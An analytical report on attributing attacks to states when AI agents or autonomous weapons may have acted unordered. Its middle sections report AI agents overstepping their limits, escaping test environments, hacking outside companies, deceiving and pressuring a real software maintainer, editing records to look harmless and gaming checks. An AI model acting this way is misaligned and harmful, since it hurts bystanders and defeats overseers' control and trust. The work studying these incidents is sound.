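# Attributing hostile acts to a state or to its malfunctioning or rogue AI

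## What must a victim find out after an attack by another state's AI?

Attribution means establishing who is responsible for a hostile act, such as a bombing, an assassination or an intrusion into a computer network. When an artificial intelligence (AI) system carries out the act, the state that owns the system may not have wanted it to happen. The victim therefore has to learn both whose system attacked and whether anyone in charge of it gave the order. The victim's choice between retaliating, demanding compensation and offering technical help may depend on the answers.

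### An invented incident

Suppose that a narrow strait separates states A and B. One night twelve drones cross it and destroy a coastal radar station in B, killing four technicians. AI software flies the drones as a group, dividing the work among them, plotting their routes and selecting targets within limits that officers set beforehand. By morning B's engineers have recovered wreckage bearing A's serial numbers from the site. A's defence ministry confirms that the drones belong to its navy, expresses regret and says that nobody ordered a strike.

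The wreckage helps B with attribution of origin, which is finding out whose system carried out the attack. It helps much less with attribution of intent, which is finding out whether the people in charge of that system wanted the attack. A strike is an ordered attack if someone with authority in A directed it, and an unordered act otherwise, whatever the cause. Responsibility for the damage depends on legal attribution, the rule by which international law treats conduct as the act of a state regardless of who wanted it. A may therefore owe B reparation even for a strike that nobody in A's government wanted.

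Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, make similar distinctions for cyber weapons. They ask which state's system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment, and they hold that answering one of these questions does not answer another. Their test for command does not require intent, since it also covers a commander who should have known what kind of thing the system would do. It could therefore cover an officer in A who never wanted the radar destroyed.

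### AI agents and misalignment

The drones' software is an AI agent, meaning an AI system that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes how most such systems work in computer networks. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, writes a plan. It then picks a tool, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, uses it, checks the result and chooses the next step. An agent can take dozens of actions this way with no human input. People choose the goal and the limits, but may see little of what the agent does.

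An AI is misaligned when its aims differ from those of its operators, even if it has nothing like malice. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for reaching a result. Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that this makes systems indifferent to the means they use, citing work at a US government centre for AI standards in which agents with flexible tools exploited loopholes and gamed the checks on their work.

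Events in the summer of 2026 strengthened this point. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* (2026) recounts how a group of OpenAI models escaped a sealed environment during a test of their hacking ability. To complete a narrow test task, they found and used previously unknown software flaws and broke into the systems of outside companies. OpenAI had not intended this and had taken steps to prevent it. In another case, Anthropic's model Claude was working on a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking contest in which the entrant looks for a hidden piece of data. The instructions stated that there was no internet access and set no boundaries. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, Claude treated the real systems it came across as part of the exercise.

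Companies ran these agents, so neither case was an attack by one state on another. But the cases show that a capable agent can attack a stranger without orders, so B cannot dismiss A's statement as technically impossible.

### The rival explanations

B's investigators have at least six accounts of the night to consider. Each is compatible with the wreckage and with A's apology.

| Explanation | What happened on the night | Whose drones | Who wanted the strike |
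|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered attack | A's admiral directed it, and the ministry is lying | A's | Someone with authority in A |
| Order carried out in an unwanted way | The admiral told the drones to stop the radar from tracking a convoy, expecting them to jam it; the software chose bombs | A's | A's admiral wanted the result but not the means |
| Malfunction | A corrupted map file placed the station inside A's own firing range | A's | Nobody |
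| Rogue AI | The software pursued an aim that no officer had given it and carried on after a recall signal | A's | Nobody in A |
| Hijacking | Intruders working for state C took over the control link | A's | Someone in C |
| Staging | C built copies, stamped them with A's serial numbers and launched them from a ship | C's | Someone in C |

The case of the admiral who expected jamming is awkward for B. The denial is narrowly true because nobody ordered a strike, but A's navy did intend to blind the radar. Similarly, in Claude's exercise, an instruction that made sense to the people who wrote it led to an outcome they had not pictured.

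A malfunction is an unordered act caused by a fault in the system, its data or its communications. A rogue AI pursues aims, or uses means, that its operators did not want and are not controlling. The two may look identical to B on the first night, but they differ in what is likely to follow. After a malfunction, the danger has probably passed once A's engineers repair the map file, but a rogue system may have no broken part to repair, and A may be unable to call off the remaining drones. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (Kraprayoon et al., 2026) takes seriously the possibility that operators could lose control of a rogue cyber agent for a sustained period. The causes it considers include misalignment, interference by an adversary and failures among several agents working together.

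The two accounts that involve state C describe a false-flag attack, which is made to look like someone else's work, and a catalytic attack, which a third party carries out to start or widen a conflict between two others. C's operation could be both. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, expects AI to make such disguise easier in cyberspace, because an attacker could direct it to write code and run operations in another group's style. A's admission is evidence against staging, but A could be mistaken, since its navy might need several days to count its drones and discover that none is missing.

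### Why earlier writing on cyberattacks dwelt on origin

Most of the older literature on attribution concerns computer networks, where the obvious difficulty was tracing the attack. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, invents a case in which a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco is attacked from a machine in Arkansas that belongs to an 84-year-old woman. A man in Greece has taken over her machine. He is a Chinese citizen and belongs to a Russian crime group, whose head recently had dinner with a friend in Russian intelligence who complained about activity at the San Francisco site. An investigator might name a machine, the person at the keyboard or the party ultimately responsible, and Lin shows that the useful answer depends on what the decision-maker wants to do.

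Accidents have only a small place in this scheme. Lin observes that attribution usually becomes a concern once investigators have decided that there was foul play. The accidents he discusses happen on the victim's side, such as a flaw in the victim's own software or a driver pressing the wrong pedal. This approach was reasonable while people typed the commands, because a man who breaks into a military computer by way of Greece and Arkansas means to do it. Investigators still have to find out who, if anyone, sent him.

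Healey (2012), in *Beyond Attribution*, had already criticized "attribution fixation", the belief that nobody can say which nation was behind an attack until technical forensics has identified the attacking machines. He wanted policymakers to start with the nation instead, holding it responsible for major attacks that come from its territory or that its citizens conduct. He argued that knowing who is to blame can matter more to policymakers than knowing who carried out the attack. He proposed a spectrum of state responsibility, because governments may ignore, encourage, support or conduct attacks. But he too assumed that someone intended the attack.

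Levite and Lee come closer to B's problem in *Attribution and Characterization of Cyber Attacks*, a 2022 chapter for the Carnegie Endowment. They want investigators to determine whether an attack was a hostile state action and, if so, whether it reflected a clear policy choice by the government or was an accidental, mistaken, overzealous or corrupt operation by a state organ or its proxy. So even before AI agents, human subordinates could carry out an attack that their government had not intended.

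The NotPetya malware spread by itself from Ukraine in 2017 and did an estimated $10 billion of damage across 65 countries. Malik and colleagues consider its origin settled by the 2020 US indictment of six Russian military intelligence officers, but they find no public documentation of who, if anyone, authorised its spread beyond Ukraine. Similarly, for Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, they find strong technical evidence of American and Israeli origin but no public record of the authorisation.

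Autonomy widens this gap by removing the human operator, whose conduct used to be evidence of intent, and by putting time between the decision and the act. An officer in A may have approved the drones' patrol limits months before the strike, and Malik and colleagues point out that such a delay lets a commander deny knowing what the system went on to do. Csernatoni and Pawlak add that responsibility becomes much harder to determine when a system finds its own targets or takes an operation beyond its original parameters, even though the state remains legally responsible for what it deploys.

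Lohn is more hopeful about the evidence. He writes that even if an AI conducted an entire attack, investigators would still have motives, the location and ownership of the attacking infrastructure, and the communications of leaders or commanders. In the strait, B could trace the infrastructure to A's navy but couldn't tell from it whether anyone had ordered the attack. A motive would make an order more likely but wouldn't prove one, since a rival nearly always has some reason to want a radar gone. Of these clues, only the communications could show B that there was an order, and A guards those closely.

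### What armed forces and cyber agencies use in 2026

Governments have moved quickly to acquire these systems, at least for cyber operations. The US cyber strategy of March 2026 promotes AI agents for network defence and disruption, Csernatoni and Pawlak report. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, that would allow their models to be used in classified systems. Just Security also cites reporting from June that Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, to deploy its Mythos model for offensive cyber operations. Anthropic had declined to release an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to the public. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion, though it struggled against a hardened network with active defenders.

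In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group had used Claude for a hacking campaign, and said it had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the work without human guidance. People had still chosen to run the campaign, so heavy automation is poor evidence that nobody ordered an attack.

It is harder to establish how much freedom armed forces give to lethal systems. In February 2026 the US defense secretary demanded unrestricted military use of Claude, and Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous lethal targeting without human oversight. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. The dispute concerned permission for future uses and does not prove that any such weapon is in service. States also publish little that would help an outsider. According to Malik and colleagues, no state has publicly disclosed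 a legal review of an AI-driven cyber tool, although international law obliges many of them to review new weapons.

### Two errors and what they cost

Before the strike, B had presumably relied on deterrence by punishment, which means preventing an attack by threatening the attacker with harm that outweighs what it would gain. Such a threat works by influencing the attacker's decision. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) note in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that an aggressor holds back only if it thinks it might get caught, and that deterrence needs an adversary able to perceive threats, weigh consequences and change its behaviour. B has caught A in the strait, but does not know whether anyone in A made a decision that the threat could have influenced.

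B might therefore punish an accident. If it bombs the drone base when the cause was an error in a map file, A's leaders, who ordered nothing, face a deliberate attack on their territory and will feel pressure to retaliate. Two governments that wanted peace are then at war. B also loses the help of the only engineers who understand the software, which it would badly need if the software had gone rogue and more drones were in the air.

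The opposite error is to excuse a deliberate attack. If the admiral did order the strike, A has removed a radar and only had to apologize. It can use the gap in B's coverage and try the same excuse next year, and other states will have noticed that the excuse worked. Lin argues more generally that deterring future attacks becomes difficult where punishment is impossible. A victim that chooses to forgive every claimed accident will have much the same difficulty.

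Four crisis exercises at RAND, a US research institute, suggest how sharply the best responses to different culprits can conflict. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how players advised the US president after an unknown culprit's cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. If China had done it, the players saw an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted China in a broad coalition. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. They judged that the United States could not mobilise against China and seek its close help at the same time. About fifty people took part, some two-thirds of them analysts and the rest current or former officials, so the exercises are better evidence of how the options conflict than of what a real cabinet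 would choose.

The players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses. B would face the same pressure on the first night, when it knows least. Levite and Lee warn that a government which first calls an event malicious will find it harder to dismiss that explanation credibly if the cause turns out to be benign. They add that even a long and serious inquiry may leave some doubt about the cause.

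Some measures, which Smith and colleagues call no-regret responses, make sense whatever the explanation for the attack. Their players suggested hardening critical networks, isolating data centres that might be compromised and preparing to neutralise dangerous drones and robots. B could strengthen the air defences of its other radar stations that same night without deciding whether A had lied. But it could not indefinitely put off deciding whether to punish A. Lohn observes that attributing a cyberattack can take months or years, and by then public outrage may have softened and retribution may have become harder to carry out.

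## Which attacks by a military AI are neither ordered nor rogue?

Attacks by a military AI range from ordered to rogue. In an ordered attack, an officer picks the target and the weapon, while in a rogue attack, software pursues something no officer wanted and nobody can call it back. In the cases between these extremes, leaders decided part of what happened. They may have set a goal, trusted a recommendation, written the rules for a patrol or put a system into service knowing it might go wrong. To place the strike in the strait on this range, B would need to learn what A's leaders wanted, what they knew beforehand and what they could have prevented.

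### Orders that leave the means open

The admiral who wanted the radar to stop tracking a convoy gave a broad order and expected jamming. Officers often give people such orders and rely on them to choose the means using training, law and common sense. An AI agent may choose differently. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) calls unsanctioned conduct by agents under test "genie behavior", a term that recalls the folk-tale spirit who grants a wish in a form the wisher regrets.

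The broader the admiral's order, the less such an act reveals about him. If he orders the drones to "stop that radar from tracking the convoy", he has chosen the target and left only the means open. A strike that follows from "keep the strait open this week" is weak evidence of what he wanted, because that order specifies no target. He also controls what the drones carry. He can send them without bombs if he wants only jamming, but if he arms them, bombing is an option whether or not he thought about it.

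### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The best-documented case of a state body losing control of the methods its AI agents used comes from Britain. The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the UK government's science department, tests the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities. From 25 to 28 July 2026, AI agents it was running acted against real people and organisations. AISI is not an armed force and was not trying to harm anyone, but it is part of the state, whereas companies ran the agents in most of that summer's other incidents.

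AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test on two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for hacking exercises. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times, and each agent had to solve a challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access, partly so that they could download tools and partly to match what a capable human attacker could do. It also switched off the filters that developers normally use to block hacking.

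Most runs went as intended, but in 10 runs AISI counted 19 actions beyond the scope of the test. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the scope in nine of 43 runs, or about a fifth.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project that had nothing to do with the test. It invented online identities to pressure one of the project's maintainers to accept the code, and it sent deceptive messages to real people. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had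 left. AISI found no real-world harm, though it acknowledged that some actions had limited effects outside the test and that several cases came close to causing harm.

According to AISI, the agents were trying to complete their task, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a misconfigured prompt wrongly implied that no solution existed within the intended limits. The prompt error cannot be the whole cause, because agents behaved the same way in some runs with correct instructions. AISI had not forbidden them to act against outsiders online or to trick people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. It had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable with earlier models, and it concedes that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

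The conduct had been going on since 25 July when general security monitoring triggered an alert on the morning of 28 July. The monitoring had detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. Later that day they cut off all users' access to the models and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. AISI then worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted. AISI also searched about 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

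The incident falls somewhere between the two ends of the range. AISI set the goal, and the agents pursued only that goal. They used means that AISI did not want and, for about three days, did not control, which satisfies the definition of a rogue AI. But unlike OpenAI's models earlier that summer, the agents did not have to break out of anything, because internet access was part of the design.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested for AISI whether a clearer order would have prevented the attack, by replaying the worst case in a simulation. They took the agent's running summary of its work at the point where it was about to submit the malicious code, then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered,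 when asked directly, that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. Yet when it resumed the task, it went on attacking in every sample, even with all 16. The researchers next added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

In the original incident, the model's written reasoning had treated the maintainer as a simulated character, often on poor grounds. One was that the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants too. The replays are limited evidence because they put the prohibition in a summary of the agent's work, whereas an operator would normally put it in the agent's instructions. Still, they suggest that forbidding an act is a weaker safeguard than withholding the means to do it. AISI could have withheld the means, since it was already using finer network controls in all its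 other evaluations.

### Mistaken recommendations that a person approves

A machine can also be wrong before anyone gives an order. The CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, September 2026) describes how such an error nearly brought the United States into a confrontation with China. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military. It warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and commanders prepared to intercept the ship.

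Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which summarises the CNN story, traces the warning to an analyst at Special Operations Command who put intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which commanders are used to trusting. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report, found the error and called off the operation.

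One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN's account rests on four anonymous sources. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

If the boarding had gone ahead, it would clearly have been an ordered attack. Chinese investigators would have found the order and might well have inferred a policy of seizing Chinese ships, when the Americans wanted only to stop a nuclear cargo that was not there. A victim that establishes an order may therefore still misread the intent behind it, unless it also learns what the people giving the order believed.

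Checking is the safeguard here, and it worked only at the last moment. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI may create false confidence in the information that reaches leaders, and a chatbot's guess formatted as a finished report is a good example. Jack Shanahan, a former head of the Pentagon's AI work, sees no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* quotes him in connection with the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

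Air-defence crews have much less time to check. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. According to findings Britain's Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The jet's identification signal was probably not working. The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. They fired to defend themselves against what they believed was an Iraqi missile coming at them. The crew of the US cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 also fired at what they took for an attacker.

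A person who is able to stop an attack may not do so. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* recounts how the crew of a US warship mistook a Navy jet for an anti-ship missile in 2024 and shot it down. Someone radioed "Stop shooting at us," but investigators found that for almost five minutes the officer overseeing the battle did not order a halt.

### Systems that work as designed

On 2 April 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and Pentagon official, reconstructs the event in his book *Army of None* (2018). The battery's equipment showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of interference between radars. An officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not order them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

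Detecting a phantom missile was a fault, but the Patriot then launched as designed, since automatic mode exists to fire at incoming missiles without waiting for a person. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, the system faced few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

Something similar could happen in the strait without any phantom. Suppose A's drones are allowed to strike any radar that is guiding a missile towards them, which is a reasonable rule of self-defence. A week before the attack, B upgraded its coastal station, and the station's new signal happens to resemble that of a missile-guidance radar. The drones mistake it for one and bomb the station. A's engineers inspect the software and find nothing broken. When A truthfully reports this, B may take it as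 a confession, because a system that worked correctly sounds like one that did what its owners wanted.

A's leaders wanted a patrol that could defend itself, and they knew the rule but didn't know about the upgrade. Testing could have helped only if somebody had thought to test for that signal. FAI's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) extends to AI agents an argument the sociologist Charles Perrow made in 1984, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow argued that highly complex systems can have what he called "normal accidents", which even flawless management cannot rule out. If he was right, A could have such an accident even if it was careful. However, A could have required a person to confirm each strike, and an officer with a chart of B's coast might have recognised the station.

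### Automated systems that provoke each other

A third Patriot incident came between the two fatal ones. On 24 March 2003 a Patriot radar automatically locked on to an American F-16. A cockpit alarm warned the pilot that a radar was tracking him, and he fired a missile that hit the Patriot's radar. Nobody was hurt. If software had also controlled the F-16's weapons, the whole exchange could have happened without a human decision.

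In a harmless example from commerce, two programs drove up prices with no human in between. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two booksellers offering a textbook about flies for millions of dollars. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other seller's program set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's. Each round of repricing therefore multiplied the prices by 0.9983 × 1.27, or about 1.27, and the more expensive copy passed $23 million before anyone stepped in. Either rule would have been sensible against a rival with a fixed price.

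The same arithmetic applies to patrols. Suppose A's software sends *a* drones for every one of B's that it detects, and B's software sends *b* for every one of A's. After *n* rounds, A's force has been multiplied by (*ab*)ⁿ. If *ab* is below 1, the encounter dies down. If it is above 1, the encounter grows until someone intervenes or one side runs out of aircraft. With *a* at 1.5 and *b* at 1, four drones become more than a hundred in eight rounds. If either side's rules permit firing when outnumbered, shooting follows, even though neither government wanted to do more than keep pace.

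Each government knows its own ratio and keeps it secret, so neither can calculate the product of the two. Either government could still have capped the number of drones or required an officer's approval above some level. Investigators may be unable to determine who started the exchange, since each side's logs would show its own system responding to the other's.

### Tolerated risk

Leaders may also deploy a system knowing that it is likely to make an unordered attack eventually, even if any particular patrol is unlikely to go wrong. Suppose that each of A's patrols has a one in 10,000 chance of ending in an unordered strike, independently of the others, and that A flies 20 a day. Over the 7,300 patrols of a year, the chance of at least one strike is 1 − 0.9999⁷³⁰⁰, or about 52 per cent. Over five years it is about 97 per cent, so the minister who approves the programme can be almost sure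 of a strike even though an officer who approves one patrol takes a tiny risk.

AISI tolerated a risk of this general kind when it left the internet open, but how much it should have foreseen is disputable. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given open internet access and disabled filters. AISI had not anticipated their extent or severity. Both can be right, because some trouble was predictable, but three days of deception aimed at strangers was much less predictable. AISI did have a recent warning from OpenAI, which had disclosed its own incident on 21 July, four days before AISI's agents began to act against outsiders.

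Competition gives armed forces a reason to accept more risk than a test laboratory would. The US defense secretary's January 2026 strategy for military AI promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers", and officials argue that the country must not fall behind China. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, several officials told CNN that different parts of the government were using different tools under different safety standards. Leaders who hurry to adopt AI under those conditions have reason to expect errors like the one involving the Chinese ship.

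FAI points out that a society can decide to accept occasional accidents rather than rebuild a technology from the ground up. That choice is easier to defend when the same people enjoy the benefits and suffer the accidents. In the strait, A benefits from the patrols, but the technicians who died were B's.

| Case | What leaders wanted | What they knew beforehand | What they could have prevented | Nearest real event |
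|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad order | The result, but not these means | That the software would choose the means | The worst means, by withholding weapons or access | AISI's agents, 2026 |
| Approved recommendation | The act, given what they believed | The machine's conclusion, but not that it was wrong | The order, if they had time to check | Chinese ship, 2026; Tornado, 2003 |
| Working as designed | The system's normal task | The rules, but not the circumstances | What testers had imagined, or more if a person confirmed each strike | F/A-18, 2003 |
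| Mutual provocation | To keep pace with the rival | Their own system's rule, but not the rival's | The escalation, with caps and pauses | F-16 and Patriot, 2003 |
| Tolerated risk | The benefits of deployment | That an act of this kind was likely | The act, by delaying or limiting deployment | AISI's open internet access, 2026 |

### Has a state that accepts the risk chosen the act?

A minister in B might object that the last row of the table is too lenient on A. They would argue that A's leaders knew the drones would probably hit somebody eventually and flew them anyway, so in effect they chose the strike. The 97 per cent chance of a strike gives this objection real force. A man who throws bricks off a roof into a busy street cannot defend himself by saying that he aimed at nobody, and A's leaders are in a similar position.

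As a general rule, though, the objection covers far too many cases. An air force that trains near a border for long enough can expect one of its aircraft to crash on the wrong side eventually, and nobody concludes that it chose the crash. B would also lose information it needs. Leaders who chose to destroy the radar probably had a use for the gap in B's coverage, and B should prepare for whatever they planned next. Leaders who merely tolerated the risk had no such plan, and the danger from them is another accident, which B might reduce by getting A to change how it flies the patrols.

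One way to separate the two is to ask whether A's leaders would have removed the risk if they could have done so without giving anything up. Usually they would. But in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described an exception he called the threat that leaves something to chance, in which a state deliberately creates a danger it cannot fully control so that its rival will back down. If A flies unreliable drones along B's coast because the danger keeps B's ships in port, A's leaders want the risk. The objection then succeeds, even though nobody in A picked the radar station as a target.

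A state can be seriously at fault for an attack it did not choose. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program meant only to measure the size of the early internet. A bug made it spread out of control, and it disabled some 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the network. As FAI recounts, a Cornell commission concluded that Morris probably had not intended the harm but had shown "reckless disregard" for the consequences. The same would be true of leaders in A who ignored both a serious warning and an easy precaution. The description fits AISI less well because its warning was only days old, though the precaution was already in use elsewhere in the institute.

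Each time the act recurs, accepting the risk also comes closer to choosing the act. AISI stopped its runs within an hour of the alert and now requires a justification before giving an agent internet access. If A grounds its drones after the first strike, that is some evidence for its claim that nobody wanted the deaths. If A flies them the next night under the same rules, its leaders are accepting a danger that has already killed four people, and B will have much better grounds for treating a second strike as their choice.

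## How can an AI's attack be traced to the people who ran it?

In the strait, A admitted that the drones were its own. If A had said nothing, B would have had to trace them from the evidence they left behind. Investigators usually do this in stages, working back from the machine to the party ultimately responsible. Each stage relies on different evidence, some of it much easier to fake than the rest.

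### Addresses, accounts and keys

An attack over the internet reaches its victim from an IP address, a number that identifies a connection to the network. Public registers list the holder of each block of addresses, so investigators can quickly trace the traffic to, for example, a cloud company, which can look up the customer who was renting the machine. But the trail often ends at another victim, because attackers work through computers they have broken into, like that of the man in Greece in Lin's example. They also work through rented machines and Tor.

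AI agents also route attacks through other people's systems. In July 2026 agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that they used a program that a customer of another firm, Modal Labs, had left open to the internet as the base for their attack. Anyone who traced the attack only to the address it came from would have suspected Modal or its customer, though neither was the attacker.

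Accounts can reveal more than addresses, because an online service provider often has a customer's email address, payment details and login history. But an attacker can give a false name, pay with a stolen card or take over someone else's account. Many intruders use stolen credentials, such as passwords or access keys (strings of characters that let a program log in as their owner). At first, a stolen key implicates only the person it was stolen from. But each key is unique, so if investigators find the same stolen keys in two places, the same intruder has probably been in both, an inference that was very important in the Hugging Face case.

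### Code, noise and signed requests

Investigators also compare an attacker's tools with those from earlier cases. Reused code, a preferred server company or comments in a particular language can connect a new attack to a known group, although an imitator can copy any of these once investigators have published them. AI weakens this method further because one model may write code for millions of customers, so two programs may resemble each other only because the same model wrote both.

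A large operation used to suggest that a state was behind it, because few other groups could pay a large team of hackers. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach*, a wiki entry on a case that the firm Gambit Security disclosed in February 2026, describes one operator who used two AI platforms to help attack nine Mexican government targets over about seven weeks. An attack on that scale would previously have needed a team. Nobody has tied the operator to a state.

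AI agents can leave a lot of evidence. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that AI-driven attacks had crossed a significant threshold. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes the main case, in which the hackers used an AI system called exploit_agent. Google's researchers found that such tools gain speed at the expense of stealth and leave conspicuous forensic traces even when they succeed. An agent might make thousands of attempts in a weekend and leave a log entry for most of them, whereas a careful human intruder might try one stolen password and then wait a week.

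Most of those entries record what the agent did to the victim's machines, so they help more in reconstructing a break-in than in identifying the people who ran it. "Russian-speaking" describes people in many countries and doesn't show whether any government was involved. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) calls the agents criminal.

Developers can make well-behaved agents much easier to trace. ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product that operates its own web browser, signs its requests to websites, according to Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent*. OpenAI's software computes a signature for each request with a secret key, and the website checks it with a matching public key that OpenAI publishes. When Willison examined such a request, the browser had identified itself as ordinary Chrome, a label that any program can use. The signature was much harder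 to imitate. It expired after an hour and covered the website and page requested, so a thief could not have reused it elsewhere.

A valid signature shows that a request came through OpenAI's systems, but not who was using the agent, since customers can direct it. An attacker can leave the signature out, so its absence shows nothing. The AI Agent Index, a database hosted at MIT, also lists published address ranges and browser labels as ways to recognise OpenAI's agents. These identifiers work well for agents whose operators want websites to recognise them.

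### The AI provider's logs

Most people who use a leading AI model reach it through the developer's servers. The developer can record which account sent each instruction, what the model did in response, where the customer connected from and how they paid. In an AI-run cyberattack, these logs may be the best evidence of origin because they cover the attacker's side of the operation, which the victim cannot see.

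Anthropic relied on such logs to investigate the Chinese state-sponsored hacking campaign of 2025, which it labelled GTG-1002. It could see the activity against all of the roughly thirty targets, while each target could have seen at most its own intrusion. Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude in mid-September, then spent about ten days mapping the campaign, closing accounts and warning the organisations affected, before going public in November.

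Anthropic could see from its logs that one set of accounts had attacked thirty organisations. Linking those accounts to the Chinese state required other evidence, such as a match with servers or methods from known Chinese operations, and Anthropic did not publish that evidence. Security researchers complained that its report contained no addresses or file fingerprints to check. A government that wanted to confront China over the campaign would have needed to trust Anthropic's attribution or see the evidence in private.

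An attacker can also avoid the provider by downloading an open-weight model and running it on their own computers, and then only the attacker has the logs. A state with its own models and data centres can also avoid using an outside provider.

### Wreckage, flight paths and memory

A drone leaves physical evidence, which is harder to fake than a log entry. Investigators can compare its wing shape, engine and wiring with those of known models, and trace the serial numbers on its parts through the companies that sold them. In 2022 Russia began attacking Ukraine with Iranian Shahed-136 drones that carried a Russian name, Geran-2. Analysts still recognised the design by comparing the wrecks with Iranian drones from the Middle East.

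Wreckage is better evidence of who made a weapon than of who launched it. When Conflict Armament Research, a group that examines captured weapons, took apart Iranian drones recovered in Ukraine, it found that American companies had made most of the components, but nobody concluded that the United States had launched the drones. Their Iranian design didn't show who had launched them either. Ukraine could be sure it was Russia mainly because it was at war with Russia.

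A weapon's flight path can help show where it was launched. In September 2019 drones and cruise missiles hit oil facilities at Abqaiq and Khurais in Saudi Arabia, and the Houthi movement in Yemen claimed the attack. A US assessment prepared for the UN Security Council that December put the drones' maximum range at 900 km and found that one of them had passed over a point about 200 km north-west of the target. The drone needed at least 200 km of its range to get from that point to the target, so it could have flown at most 700 km before reaching the point. Northern Yemen, where the Houthis were based, is farther away than that, but parts of Iran, Iraq and Kuwait are close enough. UN experts on Yemen also concluded, in January 2020, that the Houthis had probably not launched the attack. Iran denied involvement, and the range calculation alone could not prove that it was involved.

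Some drones store data that can show who launched them. After three small drones crashed in South Korea in the spring of 2014, South Korean and American investigators recovered their stored flight plans, which gave launch and return points in North Korea. On two of the drones, photographs taken in flight also matched the programmed route. This is a useful check because false coordinates are far easier to forge than a matching set of aerial pictures. North Korea denied that the drones were its own, but the denial mattered less because South Korea had the memory chips.

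In the strait, state C may have built copies of A's drones, so the serial numbers give B little help in working out who flew them. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose B starts out thinking that A is four times as likely as C to have flown the drones. If A flew them, they would certainly carry A's serial numbers. If C did, there is perhaps an 80 per cent chance that it copied the numbers correctly. Finding A's serial numbers therefore multiplies the odds by 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, and B now thinks A is five times as likely as C.

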